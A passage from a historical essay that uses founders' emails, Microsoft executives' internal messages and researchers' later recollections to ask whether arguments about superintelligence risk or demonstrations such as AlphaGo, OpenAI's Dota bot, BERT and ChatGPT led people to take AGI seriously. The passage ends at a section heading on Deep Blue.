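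The lawyers' summaries need more caution than the emails. In June 2017 Musk called Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, to ask for cheap computing power. According to PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2*, Musk's lawyers told the court that Nadella agreed. But in an email after the call, quoted by GeekWire, Musk wrote only that Nadella would talk to his cloud team and that there was "a good chance they will do it".

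### Two readers of Bostrom

On 3 August 2014, soon after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, Musk told his Twitter followers that the book was worth reading and that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", as Pasick (2014) reported in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*. In another message that day he hoped that people were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but thought this increasingly probable. (A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over control.) Newcomb (2014), in *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*, also linked his warning to the book. His worry may well be older than the book, since his biographer Walter Isaacson dates a quarrel over AI between Musk and Larry Page, Google's co-founder, to 2013.

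Altman went further in *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a blog post from early 2015, where he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He repeated the argument that an indifferent machine could wipe people out, and he called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the topic. He also knew some of the people making these arguments. In the second part of the post, he thanked Muehlhauser, who had compiled the timeline of AI risk, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, for reading drafts.

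Altman also discussed AI demonstrations in the two posts. He complained that whenever a program does something well, people redefine intelligence to exclude it, and gave chess, *Jeopardy!* and self-driving cars as examples. In a footnote he wrote that neural networks and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, had done better than he expected. His example was software that beat people at video games it had never seen, using only the screen and the controls, and he was "always surprised how unimpressed most people seem" by it.

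This is close to what the middle form of the complementary account predicts. Altman had read Bostrom, and he saw progress toward superintelligence in a general game-playing program that most people around him dismissed. But he had also been a student in Stanford's AI lab, and he remembered an adviser there who thought a single algorithm might lie behind all intelligence. That idea alone could make such a program look important. Bostrom's arguments and the program together also hadn't convinced him that superintelligence was near, since he called it "probably still decades away".

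### A plan to build it first

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", and he asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". He hoped to recruit many of the fifty best researchers, pay them as a startup would, and have a nonprofit hold the technology on behalf of the world. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

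Altman's reasoning in the email begins with the risk arguments. He would hardly have asked whether people could stop AI unless he saw some reason to stop it. But the danger alone wouldn't have led him to propose a new laboratory. He also had to believe that nobody could prevent the technology and that Google shouldn't develop it first. The email names Google as a competitor but doesn't mention any AI system.

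By 24 June Altman had a fuller plan to create "the first general AI", with safety as a "first-class requirement". He, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires would govern the project. He also mentioned a public letter on regulation, and suggested holding it back until the project was under way, when he could present it as the reflections of someone doing the work. Musk agreed to everything. This message comes closest of all to the planned use of warnings that critics such as Marx suspect. Altman was plainly thinking about when a warning would be most effective, but he didn't mention using it to attract investors, and he expected that publishing it would bring in more signatories.

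Altman may have chosen the opening of his May email to suit its reader, a very rich man who had publicly compared AI to nuclear weapons. But he had published the same fears in blog posts a few months earlier. His proposed remedy had changed, though. In the posts he wanted governments to monitor AI companies and pay for safety research, and by May he wanted to build the technology himself.

AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui, the European champion, can't have prompted the founding of OpenAI, because OpenAI announced itself on 11 December 2015 and DeepMind did not reveal the win until late January 2016. The only demonstration that plausibly influenced Altman is the video-game software in his footnote, which he mentioned to help readers guess when superintelligence might arrive, not as a reason to build it. The argument account therefore explains OpenAI's founding better than the demonstration account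 does, though the footnote gives some support to the complementary account.

The founders also measured themselves against rivals from the start. When Brockman, another founder, sent a draft of the announcement in November 2015, Musk proposed announcing $1 billion instead of $100 million so that the lab would not sound hopeless beside Google and Facebook. He promised to cover whatever other donors didn't. On launch day Altman reported that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to the new staff.

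OpenAI's founders kept hearing arguments about AI risk after the launch, sometimes from those same rivals. On 2 January 2016 Hassabis wrote to Musk objecting to OpenAI's plan to share its research openly. He passed on the Slate Star Codex essay *Should AI Be Open?* and said the plan might increase the danger to the world. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) printed the message with Hassabis's name, which an earlier release had blacked out. Musk forwarded the message, and Sutskever answered within the hour.

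Sutskever summarised the essay's worry as a "hard takeoff", meaning a very rapid jump in a machine's abilities. If that happened, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open publication would help an unscrupulous group with enough hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was right for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". Hassabis had a commercial interest in the subject, but his argument reached the founders and they privately accepted part of it. This was weeks before anybody outside DeepMind had seen AlphaGo's results, so it also supports the argument account.

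### Musk on DeepMind in February 2016

Musk sent emails on 19 and 22 February 2016, after DeepMind announced the Fan Hui result and before the match with Lee in March. On the 19th he wrote to Sutskever, Brockman and Altman that "the probability of DeepMind creating a deep mind increases every year". He thought it might not pass 50% in two to three years but would probably pass 10%. He wanted OpenAI to achieve something significant within six to nine months, so that key talent around the world would "sit up and take notice".

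Three days later Musk was more agitated. "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress," he wrote, adding that a DeepMind victory would be bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He also wrote that the company was "obviously making major progress". As the complementary account requires, his fear combined an idea from the risk arguments, that one superintelligence could end up in control of everything, with a judgment about what a particular laboratory had recently achieved.

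But neither email mentions AlphaGo or Go. The only evidence for a link is their timing, unless Musk mentioned the program in one of the two passages blacked out of the earlier message. Other events could explain the stress. Musk's email of the 22nd answered Brockman's question about how much to pay new researchers, and it mentions DeepMind's "major progress" together with its talent. He told Brockman to "go higher", but OpenAI had already raised every founding employee's salary by $100,000 the day after its launch, also out of fear of DeepMind, when AlphaGo was still a secret.

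Musk's percentages are also hard to use. He didn't say what they had been before January, so nobody can tell how much any demonstration changed them. He told colleagues in the same email that it is "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors", which suggests he deliberately estimated high.

Musk and Sutskever judged the field differently. Musk was surprised that researchers were taking so long to get machines to grasp concepts, which did not sound "super hard" to him. Sutskever answered that morning that concepts were only one obstacle among several. Machines still couldn't learn well without labelled examples or apply what they had learned on one task to another, and they were doing badly with language. He thought the field lacked key ideas. Both founders wanted to build AGI and knew the risk arguments, so their disagreement probably came from what Sutskever knew about the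 technology.

On 31 January 2018 Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told Musk in a private email that OpenAI had a credible path on the software side, self-play (training a program against itself), and that Dota and AlphaGo had "validated" it. He was reading AlphaGo as a step toward AGI, and he had already thought about the dangers. The previous September he and Sutskever had written that OpenAI's goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". But he sent the email almost two years after the Lee match, and by then he was trying to persuade Musk to keep paying.

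### The Dota bot inside OpenAI

OpenAI's Dota 2 demonstration fits the strong form of the claim better than AlphaGo does, because there are messages from before and after it. In June 2017 Sutskever sent Musk a progress report on the bot, with a separate heading for self-play as "a key path to AGI". He explained that a program playing its equals always faces an opponent of the right difficulty, so it has to keep getting smarter to win. He compared this to a group of children who find each other's company challenging, and thought the same would hold for superintelligences. Anyone who believed this would see a good Dota bot as an early result from a method with no obvious limit.

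On 11 August the bot beat a leading professional in a one-on-one match. That night Musk wrote to the founders, "Time to make the next step for OpenAI. This is the triggering event." Over the next six weeks they negotiated over turning OpenAI into a company that could raise far more money, but failed to agree. Musk had read Bostrom and acted within hours of the bot's win, so this case meets nearly all the conditions of the strong form of the claim.

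The email shows that Musk wanted a for-profit, which is why OpenAI published it, but it is less clear evidence of how he interpreted the bot. He didn't say that the match had changed his view of how close AGI was, and the sentence before those quoted is blacked out. The plan was also older than the match. Brockman had noted on 13 July that Musk no longer thought a nonprofit was necessarily the right structure, and on 21 July Musk offered a news report about China's AI ambitions as another reason to change course. Sutskever had told him that same month that OpenAI's need for funding would grow in step with its results. Musk may simply have thought that a famous victory was a good moment to raise money.

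In April 2018, Shivon Zilis, who kept Musk informed about OpenAI after he left its board, sent him a summary of a conversation with Altman about the five-player version of the bot. She wrote that the "sharp rise" in the bot's performance was apparently making people inside OpenAI worry that AGI would come sooner than they had thought. Most of the other emails report only what someone believed on a given day, but this one describes a change of mind and gives the demonstration as its cause. The account is third-hand, passed from staff to Altman to Zilis to Musk. It also concerns people who had joined a laboratory founded to build AGI, so outsiders may not have reacted the same way.

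### The same bot seen from Microsoft

Microsoft's executives were such outsiders, and they discussed the Dota bot among themselves from August 2017 to January 2018. Their thread is the closest these documents come to a natural experiment, in which events happen to sort people into groups that a researcher can compare. Musk and the executives were judging the same system in the same months, but Musk had publicly warned about superintelligence, while the executives were mostly thinking about how to sell cloud computing.

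Hours after OpenAI's launch in December 2015, Nadella asked his team whether anyone had invited Microsoft to take part, since Amazon's cloud business, AWS, "seems to have sneaked in there". In 2016 Microsoft won OpenAI's business by selling it $60 million of computing on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, for $10 million. An internal presentation listed the benefits as "thought leadership", a "halo effect" for Azure and access to new developers.

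When the bot won in August 2017, Nadella congratulated Altman, who soon replied with a much larger request. OpenAI next wanted to play a team of five bots against five humans, which would need about $300 million of computing at list prices. OpenAI could pay only part of that. Altman predicted "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI". PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now* reports that Brett Tanzer, an Azure executive, said Microsoft had expected to lose $15 million on the 2016 deal over three years, and that OpenAI would use up the computing in half that time. Jason Zander, who ran Azure, calculated that the new request would lose Microsoft about $150 million more, which made it "a non-starter".

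To change Zander's answer, the deal would have had to bring in at least $500 million of extra revenue that Microsoft couldn't get more efficiently elsewhere, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft feared that OpenAI might jump to Amazon and badmouth Azure*. He thought the publicity from "someone like Sam and Elon" would help Azure, but not enough. Microsoft's marketing staff had also taken earlier guidance to mean that the company did not want to promote machines beating humans. Altman then offered to share OpenAI's technology with Xbox, Microsoft's games business, in return for more sponsorship. The Xbox team was interested but unwilling to pay for another $35 million to $50 million of computing.

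In January 2018, Nadella told his colleagues that, "from what Elon is telling everyone", Musk felt OpenAI was on the verge of big AGI breakthroughs. Nadella thought OpenAI was pushing AI harder than any team inside Microsoft or among its partners, but he couldn't tell what its research was or how it might help Microsoft get ahead (Sherwood News, *Emails show Microsoft wasn't impressed by OpenAI's early work*, 2026).

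Scott replied that he was "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI", and complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft as "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning interchangeable chips. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI about a year earlier and had seen no immediate breakthrough either. Shum supposed that Altman's interest in beating human champions came from DeepMind's example.

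Taken alone, this is what the complementary account predicts. The man who thought in terms of AI risk saw AGI approaching, while people who didn't saw an expensive customer whose AI played video games.

The comparison is much less clear-cut, mainly because of Musk's stake in OpenAI. He had given it tens of millions of dollars (GeekWire reports an estimate of $38 million to $44 million) and had co-chaired its board. He had personally asked Nadella for the computing power, and in September 2017 he was demanding a majority of the shares in the proposed company. He had good reason to say that a breakthrough was near, whatever he believed. In private he was much gloomier, telling the other founders on 31 January 2018, three weeks after Nadella's email, that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He wasn't necessarily contradicting himself, since a lab can be close to a breakthrough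 and still lose to a richer one. But what he was "telling everyone" is poor evidence of what he thought the Dota bot showed.

OpenAI's staff had also watched the bot improve week by week, while Shum was relying on a visit he made before it had beaten anyone. And the executives had to decide whether to accept a $150 million loss with no right to the resulting technology, which even a firm believer in AGI might have declined.

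Eric Horvitz, one of Microsoft's leading AI scientists, suspected that OpenAI had chosen Dota out of "a need to show how AI can crush humans", because Musk wanted to demonstrate why people should worry about AI. So Horvitz knew what Musk was warning about, but that didn't lead him to see OpenAI's Dota bot as a step toward AGI. He suggested that OpenAI work on extending human abilities instead, and sensed little interest.

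Horvitz guessed that Musk wanted a spectacle that would frighten people. If he was right, the risk arguments helped cause the demonstration, but the founders gave other motives in their emails. Sutskever wanted to test self-play and learn to run large experiments, and Musk wanted researchers to notice the lab. In his pitch to Nadella, Altman promised breakthroughs and did not mention danger.

Microsoft's executives were nervous about refusing OpenAI, although few of them believed the AGI talk. Scott worried that OpenAI would "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and disparage Azure on the way out. Zander's worst case was that OpenAI would move to Amazon and then "land with some big new innovation" that Microsoft's competitors would share. He could fear that without thinking AGI was near, since any valuable invention could help competitors. Microsoft eventually turned down the Dota project, and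 OpenAI took it to Google.

### Why Microsoft paid in 2019

Eighteen months later Scott had changed his mind. On 12 June 2019 he sent Nadella and Gates an email that later came out in the Google case (Nadella and Scott 2019, *Thoughts on OpenAI*, which includes Nadella's reply). He wrote that he had been highly dismissive of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google's own AI group while they were competing over "the most impressive game-playing stunt", which he called "a mistake". He began to take them more seriously when they used the infrastructure they had built for games to make language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. He became "very, very worried" as he looked into the gap between Google and Microsoft.

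Scott judged Microsoft to be several years behind in the scale of its machine learning, and he gave practical details. Google had released BERT, a language model that helps computers interpret sentences. Microsoft had the design to copy but needed about six months to train its own version of the larger model, because its infrastructure "wasn't up to the task". Google had already had BERT for at least six months by then, so it gained a year to put the model into products and start on bigger ones. One measure of how well Google Search answered questions had just jumped by ten percentage points, and Gmail's auto-complete was getting "scarily good". Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, to explain "why I want us to do this".

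In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, in return for exclusive rights to supply its cloud computing and a commercial licence to its technology. Fortune (2024) and Confino (2024), in *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*, both present the investment or the email as a response to fear of rivals. The surviving text of the email supports them. In it, Scott, the CTO, does not mention AGI, superintelligence or danger to humanity.

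Scott may have discussed AGI in the redacted passages, which cover most of the email's four pages. The exhibit number begins with "DX", which usually marks a document that the defence put forward, and Google's lawyers had more reason to show a Microsoft executive blaming his own company's engineering for its lag than to show what he thought about AGI. But Hood's message of 14 July, which came out in Musk's suit, supports the same reading. She thought that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make its real money from Azure, and that the cap on investors' profits, which OpenAI had introduced to protect its mission, was so high as to mean little.

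Scott's change of mind is in some ways a better test than the Dota thread, because it compares the same person at two times. There is no sign that he took up the risk arguments between January 2018 and June 2019. But he was looking at different systems by then, and his company had struggled to reproduce one of them. Language models changed his mind after game-playing had not. That favours the view that the demonstrations themselves persuaded people, although Scott saw BERT more as a competitor's lead than as a step toward AGI. His case also suggests that some demonstrations persuade by being useful, since a search engine that suddenly answers more questions threatens a company that sells a rival one, whatever its executives think about the future of AI.

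In the public announcement, Altman said that creating AGI would be the most important technological development in human history, and Nadella spoke in similar terms, with an emphasis on safety. In private, Microsoft's executives had talked about infrastructure, search and cloud revenue, so for Microsoft the AGI language may have been no more than vocabulary, as in the weak form of the claim.

Gates opposed the investment. According to Nadella's deposition, Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own AI, but Nadella and Scott went ahead because they thought OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising than the alternatives. Nadella testified years later, as head of a company Musk was suing, but his account agrees with Scott's email. Altman had once wanted Gates as a governor of his AGI project, so he presumably thought Gates took AGI seriously. If so, that was not enough to make Gates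 support investing in OpenAI.

Competition still mattered when Microsoft prepared its largest investment in OpenAI. In an email of April 2022, Nadella recalled how IBM had let a small supplier called Microsoft provide the software for its personal computers, and wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. The two companies were negotiating by that summer. Mira Murati, a senior OpenAI executive, noted that year that staff were aiming for $100 million in revenue because Altman had told them Microsoft needed to see this before it would invest as much as $10 billion more. The deal closed in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared. ChatGPT's success may have affected the final terms, but the negotiations began before its release.

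The risk arguments could still have contributed to Microsoft's decision to invest in OpenAI without changing how anyone at Microsoft read a demonstration. Scott began his account of the three laboratories with "the scale of their ambition", which he thought was driving everything from their data centres to their chips. OpenAI had that ambition because its founders wanted to build AGI before Google did, partly because they had read about the dangers. On this view, the arguments led to OpenAI's founding, and its engineering then impressed Scott, who was indifferent to the arguments. But Google, whose lead worried Scott most, had built BERT and the infrastructure behind it without having been founded out of fear of AI.

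## What researchers and founders said afterwards

Scott wrote about his change of mind to a colleague who had to decide how to respond. Most others who came to see AI differently explained the change later, to readers or reporters. Their explanations are useful mainly for establishing the order of events, because people usually know whether they read a book before or after they tried a chatbot, and anyone can check the publication dates.

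These recollections are less reliable about causes. Hindsight distorts them, and scientists may prefer to say that evidence, rather than their friends, changed their minds. Published recollections come mostly from people who changed, because those who read a warning, tried the latest system and carried on as before rarely write about it.

### Bengio's change of mind

Bengio's *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* gave the most detailed account of such a change in August 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT came out. Since 1986 he had worked on the hypothesis that a few simple principles, like the laws of physics, might explain intelligence. In Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, an interview that the journalist Garrison Lovely recorded that autumn, Bengio said he had first come across the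 idea that AI might threaten humanity about a decade earlier. He had supervised a master's student, David Krueger, who was very worried about it, but Bengio paid little attention because he thought the danger was far off and the benefits would come first.

He then read and evaluated a preprint of Russell's 2019 book. Before that, he told Lovely, he might have said that people would simply build clever machines to do what we want. He learned from the book that this was harder than it sounded. But he still believed that AI research was on a good course overall, and he continued his own. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away and would probably work quite differently from existing systems, which made it hard to design safety measures in advance.

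When ChatGPT appeared, Bengio immediately looked for its failures. He took the incoherent answers he found as a sign that it was still far from "system 2" abilities, meaning slow, deliberate reasoning. Over the next month or two it impressed him more and more, and he decided that the best systems had largely mastered language, which he had not expected. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, although its designers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power and data. Bengio had also spent more than two years developing a method that might give neural networks the missing reasoning ability. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. By his account, he then started reading more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

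The argument account explains Bengio's case poorly. He had known about the worry over AI risk for years and understood one of the best statements of it, yet he kept building AI for more than three years after reading Russell.

The demonstration account explains the timing much better, and Bayes' rule gives a rough measure of how much the chatbots changed his mind. He didn't attach a probability to "decades to centuries", but suppose he meant a 10% chance of human-level AI within twenty years. Moving from 10% to 90% multiplies the odds by 81. If he meant 30%, the factor is still 21. Factors that large suggest that the chatbots did more than add to the existing evidence. He had argued in his own papers that deliberate reasoning needed some further ingredient. His old forecast depended partly on that belief, and GPT-4 undermined it.

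The complementary account fits his fear of AI. He told Lovely that the book and the shorter timeline went together like "one plus one equals two": nobody knows how to make AI safe, and it may arrive in five years. But the probabilities behind the two beliefs multiply. To use invented numbers, suppose he at first gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years and, if it did, a 10% chance of being catastrophic, which makes the danger 1%. If Russell's book alone raised the second figure to 40%, the danger would be 4%. If the chatbots alone raised the first figure to 90%, it would be 9%. Both changes together would make it 36%, an increase of 35 percentage points, while the separate increases total only 11.

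But this shows only that the argument and the demonstrations together made him afraid, not that the argument led him to see ChatGPT as a step toward AGI. He had already read Russell when he tried ChatGPT, and he still began by looking for reasons to dismiss it. By his own account, the systems' performance and his research on reasoning changed his view. Russell's book affected what he thought would follow if human-level AI arrived, not how soon he expected it.

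Bengio can't know what he would have thought without the book. He admitted to Lovely that, like many people, he hadn't wanted to look in uncomfortable places, and Russell may have weakened that reluctance without Bengio noticing. Other people may have influenced him too. His concern grew over the winter and spring of 2023, when his colleagues were arguing about the pause letter, which he signed. He also thanked Krueger, among others, for help with the essay. He wrote much more about what the chatbots could do than about anything colleagues said to him, as one would expect a scientist to remember it.

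There are also reasons to trust him. He was writing within months of the events, called his earlier self short-sighted, and warned that biases probably still affected his thinking. His two versions differ slightly on his old estimate, which he had given as "decades to centuries" in August before agreeing when Lovely put it at 20 to 100 years. Both versions give the same order of events.

### Hinton, LeCun and Goertzel

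Geoffrey Hinton changed his mind at about the same time, in a "slow eureka moment" over the course of February 2023, according to TIME (2023). He had spent his career trying to build systems that modelled the brain, because he believed the brain was better than the machines and that making them more like it would improve them. That month he concluded that digital intelligence might already be better than the brain, just smaller.

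Bengio described the reasoning from a talk Hinton gave in Cambridge in May. Digital computers calculate exactly, and copies of a program can share what they have learned many orders of magnitude faster than people can, because speech carries only about 39 bits a second. So a machine that worked on the same principles as human intelligence would automatically be superhuman.

Hinton reached the idea of superintelligence by comparing computers with brains, whereas Good had reached it by imagining machines that design better machines. Hinton may well have known Good's argument, but his explanation doesn't depend on it, which favours the demonstration account. Like Bengio, he interpreted the new systems using a theory he already had about how neural networks and minds work. Hanson would have expected their observations to depend on theory, but their theories didn't come from the risk writers.

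Hinton's and Bengio's changes of mind are not independent evidence, because Hinton's argument about digital hardware was one of Bengio's reasons for concern. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, told TIME for a 2023 profile that both men had thought him "pretty crazy" for expecting human-level AI around 2028. The story reflects well on Legg, but it matches their own accounts of what they used to believe.

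Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's equivalent of the Nobel Prize, with Bengio and Hinton, and understood neural networks as well as they did. He is probably the most prominent AI researcher who isn't worried about controlling a superintelligence. He publicly debated Bengio in Toronto in June 2023 about whether AI threatens human existence, so he knew the arguments and had seen the same systems.

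LeCun had long believed that language models lack something essential to human-level intelligence. Bengio had mostly agreed until GPT-4 convinced him that the gap was closing. The disagreement over ChatGPT was therefore largely about whether more computing power and data would supply the missing reasoning, and reading Russell or Bostrom cannot settle that. LeCun worked for Meta, which was developing its own language models, but working for Google did not stop Hinton from changing his mind and becoming alarmed.

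Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, had heard the arguments for longer than any of the others. In *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong*, Clark (2025) remembers being on a mailing list with Goertzel and Yudkowsky in the late 1990s. When Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, published a book in 2025 arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, Goertzel wrote a rebuttal. He accepted that nobody can be certain AGI won't cause human extinction, but called the step from uncertainty to certain death "a tremendous failure of imagination". His example shows that people can take AGI seriously without being persuaded that it means doom.

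Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) also replied to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, after critics told them that their own work would destroy the world. They complained that no single text unites the people who worry about AI safety, although this book comes closest. The lack of a shared text makes it difficult to compare researchers who "knew the arguments" with those who didn't. Bengio had read Russell, who proposes a way to make machines safer, while someone who started with Yudkowsky and Soares would have read that the only solution is not to build them. The two readers might well draw different conclusions from the same chatbot.

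Bengio, laughing, guessed to Lovely that the share of machine-learning researchers who paid attention to existential risk had gone from about 0.1% to perhaps 5%. Even if the true figure was several times higher, most of his colleagues did not make the same change he did after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out.

### DeepMind's founders and their first investor

Legg came to expect AGI long before any system could have impressed him. He told TIME that he first made his 2028 forecast more than two decades earlier, when he was a software engineer and had read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He took the forecast seriously enough to go back to university, and in 2003 he began a doctorate in Switzerland. He called his thesis "Machine Super Intelligence". He met Demis Hassabis at University College London in 2009, and they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman the following year.

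Yudkowsky may also have influenced Legg. A footnote in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, an essay on a site that carries LessWrong's posts, says Legg was introduced to the idea of AGI by a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000. Both stories could be true, since Kurzweil's book had come out only the year before.

Even if Legg did get the idea from Yudkowsky's talk, neither influence was a warning, because Yudkowsky, like Kurzweil, was still an optimist in 2000. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) recall in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that he began that year by trying to build a superintelligence himself. He realised in 2001 that it would not necessarily be friendly, and in 2003 that this problem would be hard. Goertzel, who met the teenage Yudkowsky, recalls in DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of a New York Times profile, that he seemed to think AGI was coming soon and that only he was clever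 enough to create it.

Legg later took the dangers seriously too, and has led DeepMind's technical work on AGI safety. But his story supports a different version of the argument account from the one Torres and Marcus defend, because writing and talking about superintelligence brought him into the field, and the case for fearing it seems to have come afterwards.

Demonstrations also had little effect on his forecast. In 2023, after AlphaGo, ChatGPT and GPT-4, he still expected AGI by 2028. Progress may have gone about as he expected, or he may have been attached to a prediction he had been repeating for twenty years. Either way, he didn't need the demonstrations to convince him that AGI was coming.

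Yudkowsky and Soares also write that they introduced Hassabis and Legg to DeepMind's first major funder, Peter Thiel, at a conference their institute organised. They list this among the effects of their work that they regard "with ambivalence or regret". The New York Times profile credits Yudkowsky personally with the introduction, while The Spectator's *The end is nigh* says only that he played a role. Torres traced the connection to the 2010 Singularity Summit and wrote that Hassabis approached Thiel. The accounts differ over who took the initiative, but in all of them the founders reached Thiel through the circle around the summit.

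People are usually more credible when they admit something they regret than when they boast, but it is also flattering to have been indispensable to DeepMind. It is harder to tell what persuaded Thiel, which neither the book nor the articles explain.

The introduction may still have mattered a great deal, because AGI was an unpopular aim. In *DeepMind* (2022), a set of excerpts from the company's podcast, Legg recalls that ten or twelve years earlier the notion was "lunatic fringe", and that researchers would roll their eyes and walk away. A company with that aim would have struggled to raise money from people who dismissed the idea, so one gathering of believers was more useful to it in 2010 than it would be now.

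Members of that circle have claimed a still larger effect. Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023) quotes LessWrong figures who thought their community and its allies had played "a pretty substantial role" in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They believed this had probably changed when AGI would arrive, and would have felt better about a world without any of the three companies, though they were quite uncertain. They did not want credit for the labs, but they were bound to notice their own community's influence more easily than that of Kurzweil, Google or cheaper computing. They were also describing how the labs began, not how people read the systems the labs later built.

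### Altman's post about Yudkowsky

On 3 February 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Sam Altman posted the best-known statement in support of the view that arguments about AI risk made people take AGI seriously. Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023) reproduces the post. In Altman's opinion, Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had interested many in Altman's circle in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded when AGI was far outside respectable opinion, and been "critical in the decision to start openai". He also suggested that Yudkowsky might deserve a Nobel Peace Prize.

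Altman had reasons to write this whether or not it was accurate. Yudkowsky was publicly warning that companies like OpenAI would get everybody killed, and thanking him for speeding them up was a good way to tease him. Smoking Robot took the post as Altman firing back. Yudkowsky had written the previous December that, as far as he could remember, the two had never met, so any influence probably came through his writing or through other people. Platformer wrote in *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* that Altman "excels at reassuring you that he is on your side", which is a reason for caution about his accounts of what he owes to others.

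His writing from 2015 supports part of the post, since it shows he was already worried about superintelligence when he proposed the lab. But that year he singled out Bostrom for praise. Yudkowsky could have influenced him directly, through Bostrom or through friends, and a post of a few lines written eight years later isn't enough to tell which. Many writers have since repeated the phrase about the decision to start OpenAI, including in The Spectator and the New York Times. They all rely on the same post, so the repetition doesn't make the claim any more likely to be true.

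Yudkowsky has not accepted the compliment. He and Soares write that Altman "once claimed" these things, and add in a footnote that, if the claim is true, it happened over Yudkowsky's objection that OpenAI was "a terrible, terrible idea". According to Big Think, he told the journalist Ezra Klein that on the day OpenAI launched he realised that humanity probably wouldn't survive. In a remark collected by the quotation site Quotewise, he says that a conference about what to do about the risk of AI disaster led to OpenAI, which he calls the worst possible response. Yudkowsky and Altman both connect OpenAI's founding with worries about AI, but they disagree about whether the founders had understood those worries.

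Altman's examples in the post, the funding of DeepMind and the founding of OpenAI, both predate AlphaGo's match against Lee. He credits Yudkowsky with getting people interested in AGI, but does not claim that Yudkowsky changed how anyone interpreted a particular system. If Altman was right, the arguments attracted founders to AGI before there was much to demonstrate.

### Recruiting people to build AGI

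In Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT’s First Two Years* (January 2025), an interviewer asked Altman how OpenAI had attracted so many top researchers, often with less money than its competitors. "The pitch was just come build AGI," he replied. He said the idea was so heretical at the time that it put off 99% of the world and left only talented, original thinkers.

Altman had given a different explanation sixteen months earlier. In a podcast that Fortune (2023) reported on, he called Musk "a talent magnet and attention magnet" for the young company. By 2025 Musk was suing him, and Altman's answer about the pitch doesn't mention Musk. It doesn't mention pay either, though the founders had raised every salary the day after the launch. The pitch, Musk and the money could all have helped, and in 2025 Altman chose to mention the one that made OpenAI look most far-sighted.

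If his memory is right, the pitch worked on people who already took AGI seriously or were willing to. OpenAI had nothing to show when it hired its first staff, so the pitch depended on an idea. But by his account that idea was to build AGI, which a reader of Kurzweil could accept as readily as a reader of Bostrom.

DeepMind also used discussion of AGI to select people. Legg told TIME that he often talked to job applicants about how soon AGI could arrive and what risks it might bring, because many people found the subject "completely bonkers" and he wanted to see how they reacted. Lila Ibrahim, who became the company's chief operating officer, said her conversations with him made her worry about her children's future, but she still joined. By 2023 about 600 people, a quarter of DeepMind's staff, belonged to an internal group Legg had started for people interested in AGI.

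Yudkowsky's fiction may have led some people to work in AI. According to the New York Times profile, employees of top AI companies routinely tell its reporter, a little sheepishly, that *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* inspired their choice of career. Yudkowsky began the story in 2010 to teach people to reason better. The employees' accounts are better evidence of a direct effect on careers than Altman's post, because they come from several people with little to gain by giving them. But nobody has counted these employees, and some of them might have gone into AI without the story.

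This selection makes the laboratories a poor place to test whether arguments change how people read demonstrations. A researcher who compared OpenAI's staff with outsiders who saw the same Dota bot could easily credit the staff's reading to books about superintelligence, when OpenAI had hired them partly because they already thought that way.

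## How AI milestones were described in public, from Deep Blue to 2026

OpenAI and DeepMind hired people who already took AGI seriously, but newspapers also write for people who don't. If arguments about superintelligence led the public to see AI demonstrations as steps toward AGI, reporters and columnists should have described them that way more often once those arguments were widely known. A reasonable dividing line is 2014, when Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out and Musk recommended it to his followers.

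This comparison is hard to interpret because AI systems were becoming more general over the same years. Deep Blue could only play chess, while ChatGPT can discuss almost anything, so people might have called the later systems steps toward AGI even if nobody had written about superintelligence. The most useful cases are therefore those in which someone saw the beginnings of AGI in a very narrow machine, or knew the risk arguments well and still saw only a tool.

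### Deep Blue in 1997

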